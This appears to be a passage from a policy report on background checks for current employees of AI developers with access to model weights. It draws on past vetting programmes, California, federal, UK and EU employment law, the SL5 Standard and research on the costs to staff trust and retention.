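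Outside reviewers agreed that morale was bad, but polygraphs were only part of the reason. After two computer drives containing nuclear secrets went missing at Los Alamos in 2000, former members of Congress Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton investigated and blamed the collapse in morale there on the Lee case, the search for the drives and a wildfire that had burned hundreds of homes in the town. A commission under John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, also found in 2002 that the department's security measures had hurt morale.

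Isolating the effect of the polygraph would require comparing departures among tested and untested staff, before and after 1999. No such comparison seems to have been published. Technology companies were also hiring heavily at the time, so even a clear rise in resignations would have been hard to interpret. The programme made many scientists angry, but how many left because of it is unknown.

### Background checks at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

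The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California designs and runs most of NASA's robotic spacecraft. NASA owns it, but the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) operates it and employs the staff. The government had required background checks for its own civil servants since 1953 but had no general rule for contractors, so people could work at JPL for decades without being checked.

That changed after the attacks of September 2001. A recommendation from the commission that investigated them led President George W. Bush to order common identity standards in 2004 for everyone with long-term access to federal buildings. Physics Today's *NASA privacy case reaches the Supreme Court* reports that most agencies asked for fingerprints and a few other details, while NASA read the order more strictly. In January 2007 NASA added the full check to Caltech's contract. JPL's managers told staff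 that anyone who had not completed it by October would lose access and then their job.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *NASA v. Nelson* (2011) describes the check. Employees gave their past addresses, education, jobs and references, and said whether they had used illegal drugs in the past year. Those who had used drugs also had to describe any treatment or counselling. The government then searched federal databases and sent questionnaires to former employers, schools, landlords and references. The form for references and landlords took about five minutes, but it asked for any "adverse information" about the employee's finances, mental stability, general behaviour or "other matters".

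This was the lightest standard government check, and all the employees who sued held jobs that the government classed as non-sensitive. The lead plaintiff, Robert Nelson, objected that they did no classified work and that the demands were irrelevant to their jobs, according to Nextgov's *Supreme Court hears arguments in NASA privacy case* (2010). Another plaintiff wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *The moon, Mars and now the Supreme Court* (2010) that nobody in the group had anything to hide. When this plaintiff raised the matter at a public meeting in 2007, NASA's administrator replied that anyone unhappy with the situation should go to court.

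Twenty-eight employees sued that August. A document that had appeared briefly on JPL's internal website probably increased their distrust. It listed factors supposedly relevant to an employee's suitability, including "indecent proposals" and health problems, and said that homosexuality or adultery might be a security issue if it exposed someone to blackmail. The government later told the Supreme Court that NASA did not use the list for contractors.

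A federal appeals court blocked the checks while it considered the employees' case, and in 2008 found that the question about drug treatment and the open-ended questions to references were probably unconstitutional. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Govt Petitions Supreme Court on Background Investigations*, Elena Kagan, then the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, asked the Court to reverse the decision. She had become a justice by the time the Court heard the case, and took no part in it.

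All eight remaining justices ruled for NASA in January 2011. Six of them assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution gives people some right to keep personal information private. They held that the questions were reasonable for an employer to ask, and that the Privacy Act, which limits what the government may do with personal records, gave enough protection against disclosure. The government did not have to prove that each question was necessary or the least intrusive option. The other two, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, would have held that no such constitutional right exists.

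In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court also addressed the employees' argument that many of them had worked at JPL for years and that Caltech had already checked their references. The Court doubted that Caltech had done so, since several employees had stated that they had never undergone any real background investigation. It added that an earlier check by Caltech would not reduce the government's interest in making its own. Nothing in the decision suggests that a good work record entitles someone to an exemption.

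The two sides disagreed most about what the employees had access to. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Scrutinizes NASA Background Checks in Privacy Case*, the government's lawyer, Neal Katyal, argued that a JPL badge could get its holder within 10 feet of the space shuttle while crews were preparing it for launch. The plaintiffs accepted thorough checks for work that required them, but did not think unclassified research did. NASA might have avoided some of the conflict by giving these researchers badges with more limited access.

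The government did not give Caltech any adverse information it found about JPL employees, so an employee's managers would not learn about an old arrest or drug treatment. The employees still worried that the records would leak, and the Court replied that any stored data could be stolen. Every vetting programme creates records that a foreign intelligence service would like to read, and in 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people from its background investigation systems.

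The Ninth Circuit sent *Nelson v. NASA* back to the trial court in April 2011. No published count shows how many employees left JPL over the checks. The lawsuit cannot substitute for one, because many NASA workers complained but only those at JPL sued.

### How far the comparisons go

The table separates counted outcomes from unknown ones. It lists an agent as found only if a public source credits the programme itself with the discovery.

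| Programme | Existing staff covered | Removed, moved or left | Agents found | Courts and reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US loyalty programme, 1947–53 | All federal employees, by a name check | 560 removed or refused, 6,828 left or withdrew (both include applicants) | None reported by 1950 | Supreme Court barred the central board from reopening favourable decisions |
| Executive Order 10450, May to December 1953 | All federal employees, with fuller checks for sensitive posts | 1,086 dismissed, 1,400 resigned (both include recent appointees) | None reported | Supreme Court limited it to jobs connected with national security |
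| British positive vetting, Foreign Office, 1952–55 | Holders of posts with top secret work | 4 moved, none resigned | None reported | Ministers' review asked for more attention to character |
| Energy Department polygraphs, 1999–2006 | Up to about 20,000 laboratory and other staff | No public count | None made public | National Research Council found the test too inaccurate |
| JPL background checks, from 2007 | All staff | No public count | None made public | Supreme Court upheld the questions |

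The record shows no agents caught by these programmes, but it may understate their effect. Governments may keep a successful case secret, and some people who resigned in the 1940s and 1950s may have been spies. However, the known spies from these workplaces were exposed by broken codes, defectors and investigations of particular leaks. These programmes give an employer no reason to expect a single round of vetting to identify agents.

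The loyalty programmes are a poor guide to how many people an AI developer would lose. They punished political beliefs and private lives as well as conduct, at a time when an accusation could end a career anywhere. They also covered millions of people who had no access to secrets. A developer that vetted only staff with access to its model weights, and asked only about foreign ties, money and outside work, should expect fewer removals for irrelevant reasons, though it would find resignations just as hard to interpret.

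Britain's experience is closer to an AI developer's situation in one respect, because its vetting concentrated on posts with access to the most important secrets. But the Foreign Office could move an officer to another embassy or desk at the same rank. A large AI developer may have comparable jobs in its consumer products, but at a small one almost every technical role may involve the model weights. An AI engineer who resents the questions can also often take the same skills to a competitor, which a British diplomat in 1952 could not do.

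The weapons laboratories' scientists were more like AI developers' staff, because they were highly qualified and used to open research. However, they had chosen classified work and had already gone through a full background investigation. They were objecting to one further test with weak science behind it. Their anger suggests that AI researchers would ask for evidence that a vetting method works, but it does not show how they would react to a questionnaire or a check of their outside business interests.

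JPL is the closest match for employees who had never been vetted, but its check was shallow, and NASA was responding to a general order on building access rather than to a particular spy. The Supreme Court ruled only on what the Constitution allows the government to ask, and any privacy protections in the Constitution mostly restrain governments. A private company's questions to its staff fall under employment, privacy and discrimination laws that the Court did not consider.

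## What an AI developer can ask of current employees

NASA acted under a presidential order when it checked the staff of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. An AI developer has no such authority, but it has some freedom as an employer. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in California. Employment there is normally "at will", meaning either side can end it at any time for any lawful reason. A developer can therefore make a background check a condition of keeping a job, or access to model weights, unless the employee's contract promises otherwise.

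Employment and privacy laws restrict how the developer can gather information for the check and what it can do with the results.

### Government and private powers compared

The table compares a federal investigation for a security clearance with a check by a private employer in California.

| Subject | Federal government | AI developer in California |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal records | Searches FBI and police records, including arrests | Can buy a report, generally limited to the past seven years; can't ask about most arrests that led to no conviction |
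| Financial records | Searches credit reports and reports of suspicious transactions | Can buy a credit report for certain roles, including those with access to trade secrets |
| Foreign contacts and travel | Requires people to report them and can search travel records | Can ask, and can require reports by contract, but can't search travel records |
| Intelligence files | Can search them | Has no access unless an agency helps |
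| Polygraphs | Some agencies require them | Can't require one; can request one only while investigating a specific loss |
| Interviews | Investigators interview the person and others who know them | Can interview the employee and anyone else willing to talk |
| Continuous checks | Runs them under the consent in Standard Form 86 | Can monitor its own systems; may need new consent for each outside report |
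| Penalty for lying | Up to five years in prison | Usually dismissal |
| Appeal | Gives written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal | Needs to offer no general appeal, but must let people answer some findings |

A developer can't close these gaps by applying for clearances for its staff. As RAND explains, a government agency has to sponsor the applicant, and the applicant must need classified information for official duties. A developer with a classified contract can get clearances for the people working on it, but an engineer who looks after the weights of a commercial model may never handle a classified document.

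The law allows employers to check more than they usually do. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. A developer could also ask about outside jobs, company directorships, foreign funding and recent travel.

Developers are also hiring people who know how to use employees' answers to vetting questions. Constantin reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. A former intelligence officer may recognise a suspicious pattern of travel, but no longer has access to the agency's files.

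### Consent and notice for outside reports

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when an employer buys a background report from an outside agency. The employer must tell the employee in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and must get written permission. Before the employer dismisses or demotes someone because of the report, it must normally give them a copy and a summary of their rights.

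California adds requirements through the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). The federal definition of an investigative report covers information from interviews with people such as neighbours and associates, while California's covers information from any source, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a law firm's guide to the state's employment rules. Under the Act, as published by FindLaw, the employer must name the agency and describe the nature and scope of the investigation. The form must have a box that employees can tick to receive a copy of the report, which the employer must send within three business days of getting the report. Employees can also inspect the agency's file on them, according to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*.

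These rules make continuous vetting awkward. The Federal Trade Commission interprets the FCRA as allowing one permission to last for a person's whole employment. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2019) described state law as ambiguous on whether an employer needs new permission for each report. An early version of the bill would have allowed a single permission to cover repeated reports, but the statute as it stood in January 2025 did not include that change. A cautious developer would therefore ask again before every report, which is manageable for yearly checks but would become tiresome if they were monthly.

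If an employer makes a mistake, an employee can claim actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater. Seyfarth notes that courts have given little guidance on whether the sum applies to each report or each violation. The $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions, according to Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010). If a developer used a defective form for 2,000 employees and each won a separate claim for one violation, it would owe at least $20 million. That outcome is unlikely, but a lawyer's review of the form would cost much less.

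ICRAA exempts employers from its notice, consent and copying rules when they order a report because they suspect the employee of wrongdoing. Once Google had noticed Linwei Ding's uploads, it could have hired investigators without telling him, but the rules would have applied to a routine outside check of all staff.

A developer that does its own checking also avoids much of this procedure. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) explains that the FCRA applies only when the employer uses an outside agency, and that ICRAA covers an employer's own research only if the employer obtains certain public records, such as convictions, lawsuits and tax liens. The developer's security staff could interview an employee, read the company's access logs and search foreign business registers for the employee's name. The register search needs legal advice, because some foreign registers might count as public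 records under ICRAA.

Other privacy rules still apply to in-house vetting. California's constitution protects privacy against private organisations as well as the government, so employees can sue over a serious intrusion that their employer can't justify. Since 2023 the state's general privacy law has let employees of larger companies request the personal information their employer holds about them, with some exceptions. State law also bars employers from demanding passwords to personal social media accounts, though employers can read public posts.

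### Rules that differ for applicants and current staff

In California, employers have little more freedom to look into the criminal records of current employees than those of job applicants. Since October 2023, the state's rules on criminal history have counted an existing employee as an "applicant" if the employer reviews their record because of a change in ownership, management, policy or practice, according to National Law Review's *Background Check It Out*. A new vetting rule for existing staff is a change of policy, so an employee of ten years gets the same protection as someone with a job offer.

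The employer must assess each case individually. Suppose a background check shows that an engineer was convicted of fraud six years ago. The developer would have to consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job. If it still meant to remove the engineer, it would have to send a preliminary notice and allow at least five business days for a reply, according to Fisher Phillips' *New California Background Check Requirements Take Effect October 1*. It would then have to reconsider the case and send the engineer its final decision. The limits on using criminal records also apply to decisions about promotion, training, discipline and dismissal, according to Seyfarth.

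Credit reports are easier to justify for employees with access to the most sensitive information. California bars most employers from using them but makes exceptions for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets that the company takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights should qualify. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), the employer has to tell the employee which exception it is using, so it must identify one that covers the employee's job before ordering a report. A receptionist with no access to secrets would probably fall outside the exceptions.

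Federal law protects current employees from health questions more than it protects applicants with a job offer. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can ask medical questions after making a job offer and before work starts, as long as it asks everyone offered the same type of work. Medical questions for current employees must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. Standard Form 86 asks about some mental health conditions, so a developer that gave the whole form to existing staff could break the law with those questions alone.

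In *Loder v. City of Glendale* (1997), California's Supreme Court allowed the city to test all job applicants for drugs but not all current employees seeking promotion, partly because an employer can observe its own staff at work. The case concerned a public employer and a physical test, so it does not settle what a private company can ask in a questionnaire. An employee disputing late vetting could still make the same argument, and the developer would then need to explain what it had not learned from years of working with that person.

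### Lie detectors

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or even suggesting that applicants or current employees take a lie-detector test, and from punishing anyone who refuses. Because even suggesting a test is banned, a developer couldn't avoid the ban by making the test voluntary.

The exemption most relevant to an AI developer covers investigations of a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employer can request a polygraph only if the employee had access to the missing property and the employer reasonably suspects they were involved. It must explain the grounds in writing beforehand. It can't dismiss the employee for the test result or for refusing the test without other evidence. California law also forbids employers to make a polygraph a condition of keeping a job.

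Under the US Employee Polygraph Protection Act, a private developer whose weights were stolen could not ask everyone with access to take a polygraph, only those it had reason to suspect. The Act doesn't apply to government employers, and it lets certain federal security agencies test some contractors' staff. A private developer loses little by being unable to screen its staff this way, because the National Research Council expected polygraph screening to flag many innocent people.

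### Nationality and foreign ties

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from discriminating by national origin, which includes a person's birthplace and ancestry. It protects foreign citizens working in the United States as well as Americans. It exempts jobs that require a clearance or similar approval under a federal security programme, but a company's own vetting scheme does not seem to qualify.

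A different statute, the Immigration and Nationality Act, covers discrimination by citizenship in hiring and firing. It protects American citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not engineers on temporary work visas. Title VII still protects those engineers, because a rule against Chinese citizens could easily amount to discrimination by national origin.

A rule can also be unlawful in California without mentioning nationality. Under the Fair Employment & Housing Council's *Consideration of Criminal History in Employment Decisions Regulations* (2017), a policy that disproportionately harms a protected group must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. A question about close relatives in China will mostly affect employees from Chinese families. A developer could make a good case for asking it of someone who can copy the weights, but a much weaker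 one for asking the sales team.

Export controls give developers a separate reason to consider nationality. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident or has asylum. Just Security's article recommends that AI developers adopt technology control plans. Defence and semiconductor companies have used these plans for decades to set out who can see what, and under which conditions.

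These plans need not exclude people because of their nationality. The article's model is a section of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules for exporting American defence technology. Under that section, nationality alone does not bar someone from access, and the employer instead screens for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, or business ties. The section was written for foreign companies that receive American defence goods, so an AI developer would be adopting the test voluntarily.

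Screening employees by their foreign contacts is fairer than screening them by nationality, and should work better. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A check that flagged all of them would leave investigators most of the research staff to examine. Screening by contacts will still flag many people for visiting their parents, so investigators also need to ask about the nature of each contact.

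Under the article's proposal, the depth of vetting would depend on how much harm an employee could do. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government restriction lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous capabilities would have their contacts reviewed. The few who can move raw model weights or disable safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, with criteria adapted from the government's clearance guidelines.

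Even after vetting an employee, a developer still needs an export licence where the law requires one. The Commerce Department briefly required licences for two Anthropic models in June 2026. The developer must apply separately for each foreign employee and keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. American policy is to refuse licences that would give Chinese citizens access to technical data on weapons, however clean their records. Just Security suggests keeping Chinese employees out of tests that might produce such data, while letting them keep their general access to models.

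### The dispute over the right to see a report

Lyons told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence. He argued that an employer should not have to share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. He asked Congress to override the state law and give companies, particularly in technology, federal authority to make these checks.

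His concern is reasonable, because a planted agent who ticked the box on the form would soon receive a document showing which of their connections the investigators had found. The agent would also learn what the investigators had missed, and could warn their handler or prepare a better story. If the report drew on a confidential informant, it might reveal the informant's identity.

But "prevents" is too strong. ICRAA allows an outside firm to assess employees if it follows the procedure, and the notice and copying requirements no longer apply once the employer suspects someone of wrongdoing. It also doesn't restrict most in-house interviews. Lyons is right about routine checks by outside specialists, which matter most to smaller developers that can't afford their own investigators. His organisation works with companies to counter espionage, so it has an interest in making such checks easier.

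The main argument for keeping the right is that investigators make mistakes. In its findings, the California Civil Code's *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act* calls for agencies to be fair, be impartial and respect privacy. Those aims matter even more in a search for spies, because nearly everyone flagged will be innocent. Many different Chinese names are spelled the same way in the Latin alphabet, so an investigator could easily attribute a stranger's job at a military institute to an AI engineer. The engineer is the person most likely to spot the mistake, but only if someone tells them what the investigator found.

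Another reason comes from Lyons's own testimony that researchers who join foreign talent programmes often do not know a government agency is behind the sponsor. An employee who learned this from a report could explain how the approach happened and help the company recognise the next one, but one who lost access without explanation would have no reason to help.

Just Security proposes a narrower override than Lyons does, in which Congress would set aside only the procedural requirements, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. The article also suggests that government agencies could withhold sensitive information and send the developer a recommendation about access. This would protect sources, but employees couldn't respond to the reasons for a recommendation if they weren't given any.

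Congress could adapt the FCRA's existing rules for investigations of suspected misconduct to counterintelligence checks. Under those rules, an employer that takes action must give the employee a summary of the findings but can withhold the sources. For counterintelligence checks, Congress could require the employer to provide the summary before the employee loses the job, with time to reply. A planted agent would still learn something from the summary, but much less than from the full report. The government accepts a similar risk when it gives people written reasons for revoking their clearances.

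### Britain and the European Union

A developer with offices in London or Paris can't use its Californian procedure there. Both cities fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in modified form after leaving the EU. The most important difference is that regulators doubt employees can freely consent to a check when they might lose their job for refusing, so the developer normally needs another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the employee's. It must also collect no more data than it needs. Employees have a general right to a copy of their personal data, so moving a check abroad would not avoid the disclosure that worries Lyons.

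In Britain, an employer can ask for a basic criminal record check, which shows only convictions that the law does not yet treat as spent. It is a crime to make employees obtain their police records through a data request and hand them over. The Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, so it protects foreign engineers from discrimination based on nationality. The Act also allows proportionate action to safeguard national security. A private developer might try to use this exception but could not count on it.

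British employees are harder to dismiss than Californian ones. They can challenge a dismissal as unfair after two years in the job, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. The employer then has to show that it had a fair reason and followed a reasonable procedure, which would be difficult if it had dismissed a long-serving engineer over an unexplained flag. As in the United States, a company needs an approved sponsor to obtain government clearance for its staff.

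EU countries add their own employment rules to the GDPR. An employer can process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law specifically allows it, and in many countries that rules out routine checks. In Germany, a company with a works council needs the council's agreement before it introduces a staff questionnaire or software that can monitor employees. A developer that wants one worldwide standard may have to give its most sensitive access only to employees in countries where it can carry out the checks.

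### The SL5 Standard's private scheme

The SL5 Task Force has tried to design the strongest vetting that a private company can do alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft dated March and released in May, sets out the scheme. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this does not commit either company to adopting it.

The standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. Obligations increase with each level. These levels are separate from RAND's security levels, which rank a company's defences. An employee's length of service does not lower the level, because it is set by the job.

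| Sensitivity level | What the employee agrees to | Checks and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Confidentiality and monitoring | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks and account audits; recheck every 18 months at level 1 |
| 3 | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside work | More monitoring than at level 2 |
| 4 | Also to report travel and accept joint approval of critical operations | Adds interviews with the employee and references |
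| 5 | Also to follow special rules for handling weights and accept restrictions after leaving | Adds intensive monitoring; recheck every 13 months |

Employees at every level complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's but checked only against sources that a company can lawfully use. The company also rechecks people when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring raises a concern. For a hypothetical developer with 2,000 employees, rechecking everyone every 13 to 18 months would mean about 1,330 to 1,850 rechecks a year, a heavy workload for a company of that size.

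These intervals are much shorter than the five years between questionnaires for American contractors with clearances. The shorter intervals make sense for staff with access to the weights, because the known technology insiders began their misconduct soon after they were hired, but are harder to defend for everyone else. Just Security's proposal would spare most employees the detailed questionnaire, which seems better because California and the EU both expect employers to justify what they ask of each group.

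Some of the obligations may also be unenforceable in California. The state does not enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so the restrictions on former employees could protect secrets but probably could not keep an engineer from joining a rival. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in California and Illinois among their unresolved problems, along with how to run equivalent checks on foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices.

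The draft calls private vetting "inherently limited" and leaves open whether it can ever be enough for security level 5. Developers may need government involvement through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new legal powers. The draft lists these options without detailing how they would work, so a developer can start building the private scheme now but can't yet follow the government route.

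### What the government has offered

The US government moved towards that route on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, by 3 October, to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as threat intelligence, joint security tests and protection for data centres.

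The memorandum's wording commits the government to very little. An agency could satisfy it by sharing threat reports without checking any employees. The memorandum created no new power to search government files for a private employer and no right for a company to demand help. It also made everything subject to existing law and available funding.

There have been few public signs of progress since then. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in December that the NSA was working with developers against foreign espionage, though that work may not involve vetting anyone. No agency appears to have announced a vetting service that developers can use. At the end of November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still argued that Washington should treat the developers' security as a national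 responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions.

In an agenda published in July, Gekker and colleagues describe two forms government vetting could take. The government could extend its clearance system to AI researchers in sensitive roles, even if their work is not classified. Or it could run selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance. They want periodic rechecks under either approach, and a new check whenever someone's access changes significantly.

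Full clearances would bring the most thorough investigation, criminal penalties for lying and an established appeal process. But the queues are long, and the rules generally reserve clearances for American citizens, which would exclude many of the researchers already doing the work.

Selected checks look more practical for existing staff. A developer could send the government the names of the 50 or 100 people who can copy its model weights, with their written consent, and request the one search the developer can't do itself. An empty result would prove little, since the government's own investigations repeatedly cleared Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba. A match could be valuable, but an employee outside the clearance system would have no established way to contest it, so any such service would need its own appeal process before it started.

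Experts seem to regard other measures as more urgent than government checks. Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders and specialists and held a workshop to rank possible measures. Enhanced background checks came tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance. The agenda also estimates that a developer would need at least five years, with active support from national security agencies, to reach security level 5. A developer that postponed checking its existing staff until the government was ready to help could wait for much of that time.

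## What vetting current staff costs in trust and departures

A developer that starts vetting without the government's help will ask current staff to accept checks that nobody mentioned when they joined. Some of them will have turned down other offers or moved country to take the job.

Psychologists use the term "psychological contract" for what employees believe they and their employer owe each other, most of it unwritten. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) cites research showing that employees who think their employer has broken this contract can turn against the employer. A new vetting rule may break no written promise, but someone who joined an open research laboratory can still feel that the company has changed the terms they accepted.

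Late vetting also implies suspicion. Job applicants expect to be asked for references, but a long-standing employee who gets the same request may wonder what they have done wrong. Usually they have done nothing, and the employer is vetting them because the model weights have become more valuable. If the employer doesn't explain this, employees will guess at the reason, and those with family in China will probably assume the check is about them.

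A programme that gives loyal people a grievance could harm security as well as morale, because most known insiders turned against their employer after joining. There is no count of departures linked to the protests at the weapons laboratories and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, so the available numbers come from other kinds of research.

### Fair procedure and supportive management

Research on procedural justice starts from the idea that people care how an employer reaches a decision as well as what it decides. Under the definition Moore and colleagues use, a procedure is fair if the employer gathers accurate, unbiased information, lets employees have their say and offers an appeal. A developer that withdrew someone's access over an unexplained flag would fail at least the last two tests.

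*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017), by Moore's team at Carnegie Mellon University, examines whether employers that treat people well suffer less theft and sabotage. In August 2016 the team surveyed a network of insider-threat specialists, and 23 of about 90 organisations gave usable answers. One person at each organisation estimated how well supported and fairly treated its staff felt, and how often they misused its computer systems.

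On the survey's scales, each extra point of support was associated with about one point less misconduct (a slope of −1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.71 to −0.41). The slope for fairness was weaker, at −0.35. Both results were statistically significant, but the survey is weak evidence. Each respondent guessed both how the organisation treated its staff and how much misconduct it had, so someone who disliked their employer could have rated it badly on everything. Only 22% of the 23 respondents answered every question. Misconduct might also have caused the lack of support, for example if an organisation became stricter after several thefts.

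The team also rated three real insider attacks and found that perceived support was low in all of them. This adds little evidence, because they had picked cases in which the attacker was disgruntled.

Their simulation estimates how much the relationship could matter if it is real. It models an organisation of about 1,000 people, 18% of them disgruntled, and assumes that 0.2% of the disgruntled attack each year, which produces about six incidents in 20 years. If employees become dissatisfied half as fast and recover 50% faster, the number of incidents falls by half. This result depends largely on the assumption that every attacker starts out disgruntled, but a planted agent might be happy at work.

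*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, a later article on the same research, recommends supportive management alongside security controls. It reports that specialists in a follow-up survey worried that relying heavily on controls would damage trust and drive away valued employees. It also cites evidence that controls can strengthen the relationship with staff if the employer applies them consistently and explains them clearly. For vetting, consistency would mean checking executives under the same rules as engineers with the same access.

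### Studies of electronic monitoring

Continuous vetting resembles electronic monitoring, which researchers have studied much more. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples and reported each relationship as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring |
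|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or breaking rules | 11 | 0.09 |

These effects are small. A correlation of −0.10 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in job satisfaction. The effect also varies widely between workplaces, and in some, monitored staff may be slightly happier.

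The link between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour is the most awkward for a security programme. Siegel and colleagues suggest that employees who see monitoring as a sign of distrust may retaliate. But employers with more misconduct may also be quicker to install monitoring, and the correlation fits both explanations.

The type of monitoring seems to matter. Monitoring's correlation with satisfaction was −0.31 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.10 when it didn't. Performance targets had a similar association. Security logging at an AI developer doesn't give engineers feedback on their speed, so it may annoy them less than these systems annoy call-centre workers. But vetting covers debts, relatives and holidays, which workplace monitoring mostly does not.

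An AI developer should apply these numbers cautiously. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and many of the field studies took place in call centres. In one laboratory study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. The analysis also didn't cover resignations, and a slightly less satisfied engineer may still stay for years.

Tomczak (2017) makes five recommendations for monitoring performance, including being open with staff, monitoring only work-related behaviour, and developing people rather than deterring them. A vetting programme can be open with staff, but it can't fully limit itself to work-related behaviour or avoid deterrence, because foreign contacts are mostly private and deterrence is part of its purpose. It can come closest by asking only about matters that bear on the person's access and explaining why it asks.

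### How many AI researchers come from abroad

Questions about foreign ties will affect a large part of the staff. The 70% estimate that Just Security cites comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET listed the 100 researchers at American institutions who had the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 who scored highest on an index combining the two. Because the lists overlapped, they contained 217 people in total. Of these, 70% were foreign-born or foreign-educated, including 50 from China and 14 from India.

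This figure applies less well to AI developers than it seems to. About 74% of the 217 held university posts while publishing, and most were late in their careers or retired. "Foreign-educated" could also include an American who took a master's degree in London.

In *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, Fry and Glennon (2025) studied a younger group, 1,757 graduates of leading American doctoral programmes in AI. Over half had taken their first degree abroad, and almost 30% came from low- and middle-income Asian countries, mainly India and China. Immigrant graduates were more likely than Americans to join top AI firms, so immigrants' share of research staff there may be even higher. A Paulson Institute study, reported in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, found that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated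 from Chinese universities.

No developer publishes its own figures. But a company that lost even a modest share of these researchers would have trouble replacing them, because its rivals recruit from the same small group.

### Scientists of Chinese descent after the China Initiative

From 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and related offences linked to China. It investigated many university scientists, often over undisclosed Chinese funding or posts. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022.

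The survey found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving the country, yet 89% still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Xie and colleagues surveyed people they could reach instead of drawing names at random (a convenience sample), and they warn that this could bias the results. Frightened scientists may have been more eager than others to respond, or too nervous to do so.

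Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the published study, reports that 45% of the scientists with federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. Among the 445 respondents who intended to avoid applying, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 65% worried that their work with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. An employer designing a vetting questionnaire could cheaply reduce the fear of mistakes by giving people a set period to correct their answers without penalty.

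Xie and colleagues also counted departures by tracking authors with Chinese surnames whose listed institutions changed from American to foreign. The number leaving rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and Stanford SCCEI puts the increase after the initiative began at 75%. In 2021, 67% of those who left went to mainland China or Hong Kong, up from 48% in 2010.

The initiative probably caused only part of this rise. Departures were already growing before 2018, Chinese institutions were offering more money and prestige, and the last two years of the data fall during the pandemic.

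Most leading AI researchers of Chinese origin have stayed in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) tracked 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, KrASIA reports, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere. This is a loss of about 2.3% a year, over a period that included most of the China Initiative.

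Many more scientists consider leaving the country than actually leave, although the two studies cover different groups. This offers an AI developer only limited reassurance, because changing employer is much easier than emigrating, and a researcher who moved from one Californian laboratory to another would count as having stayed in the country.

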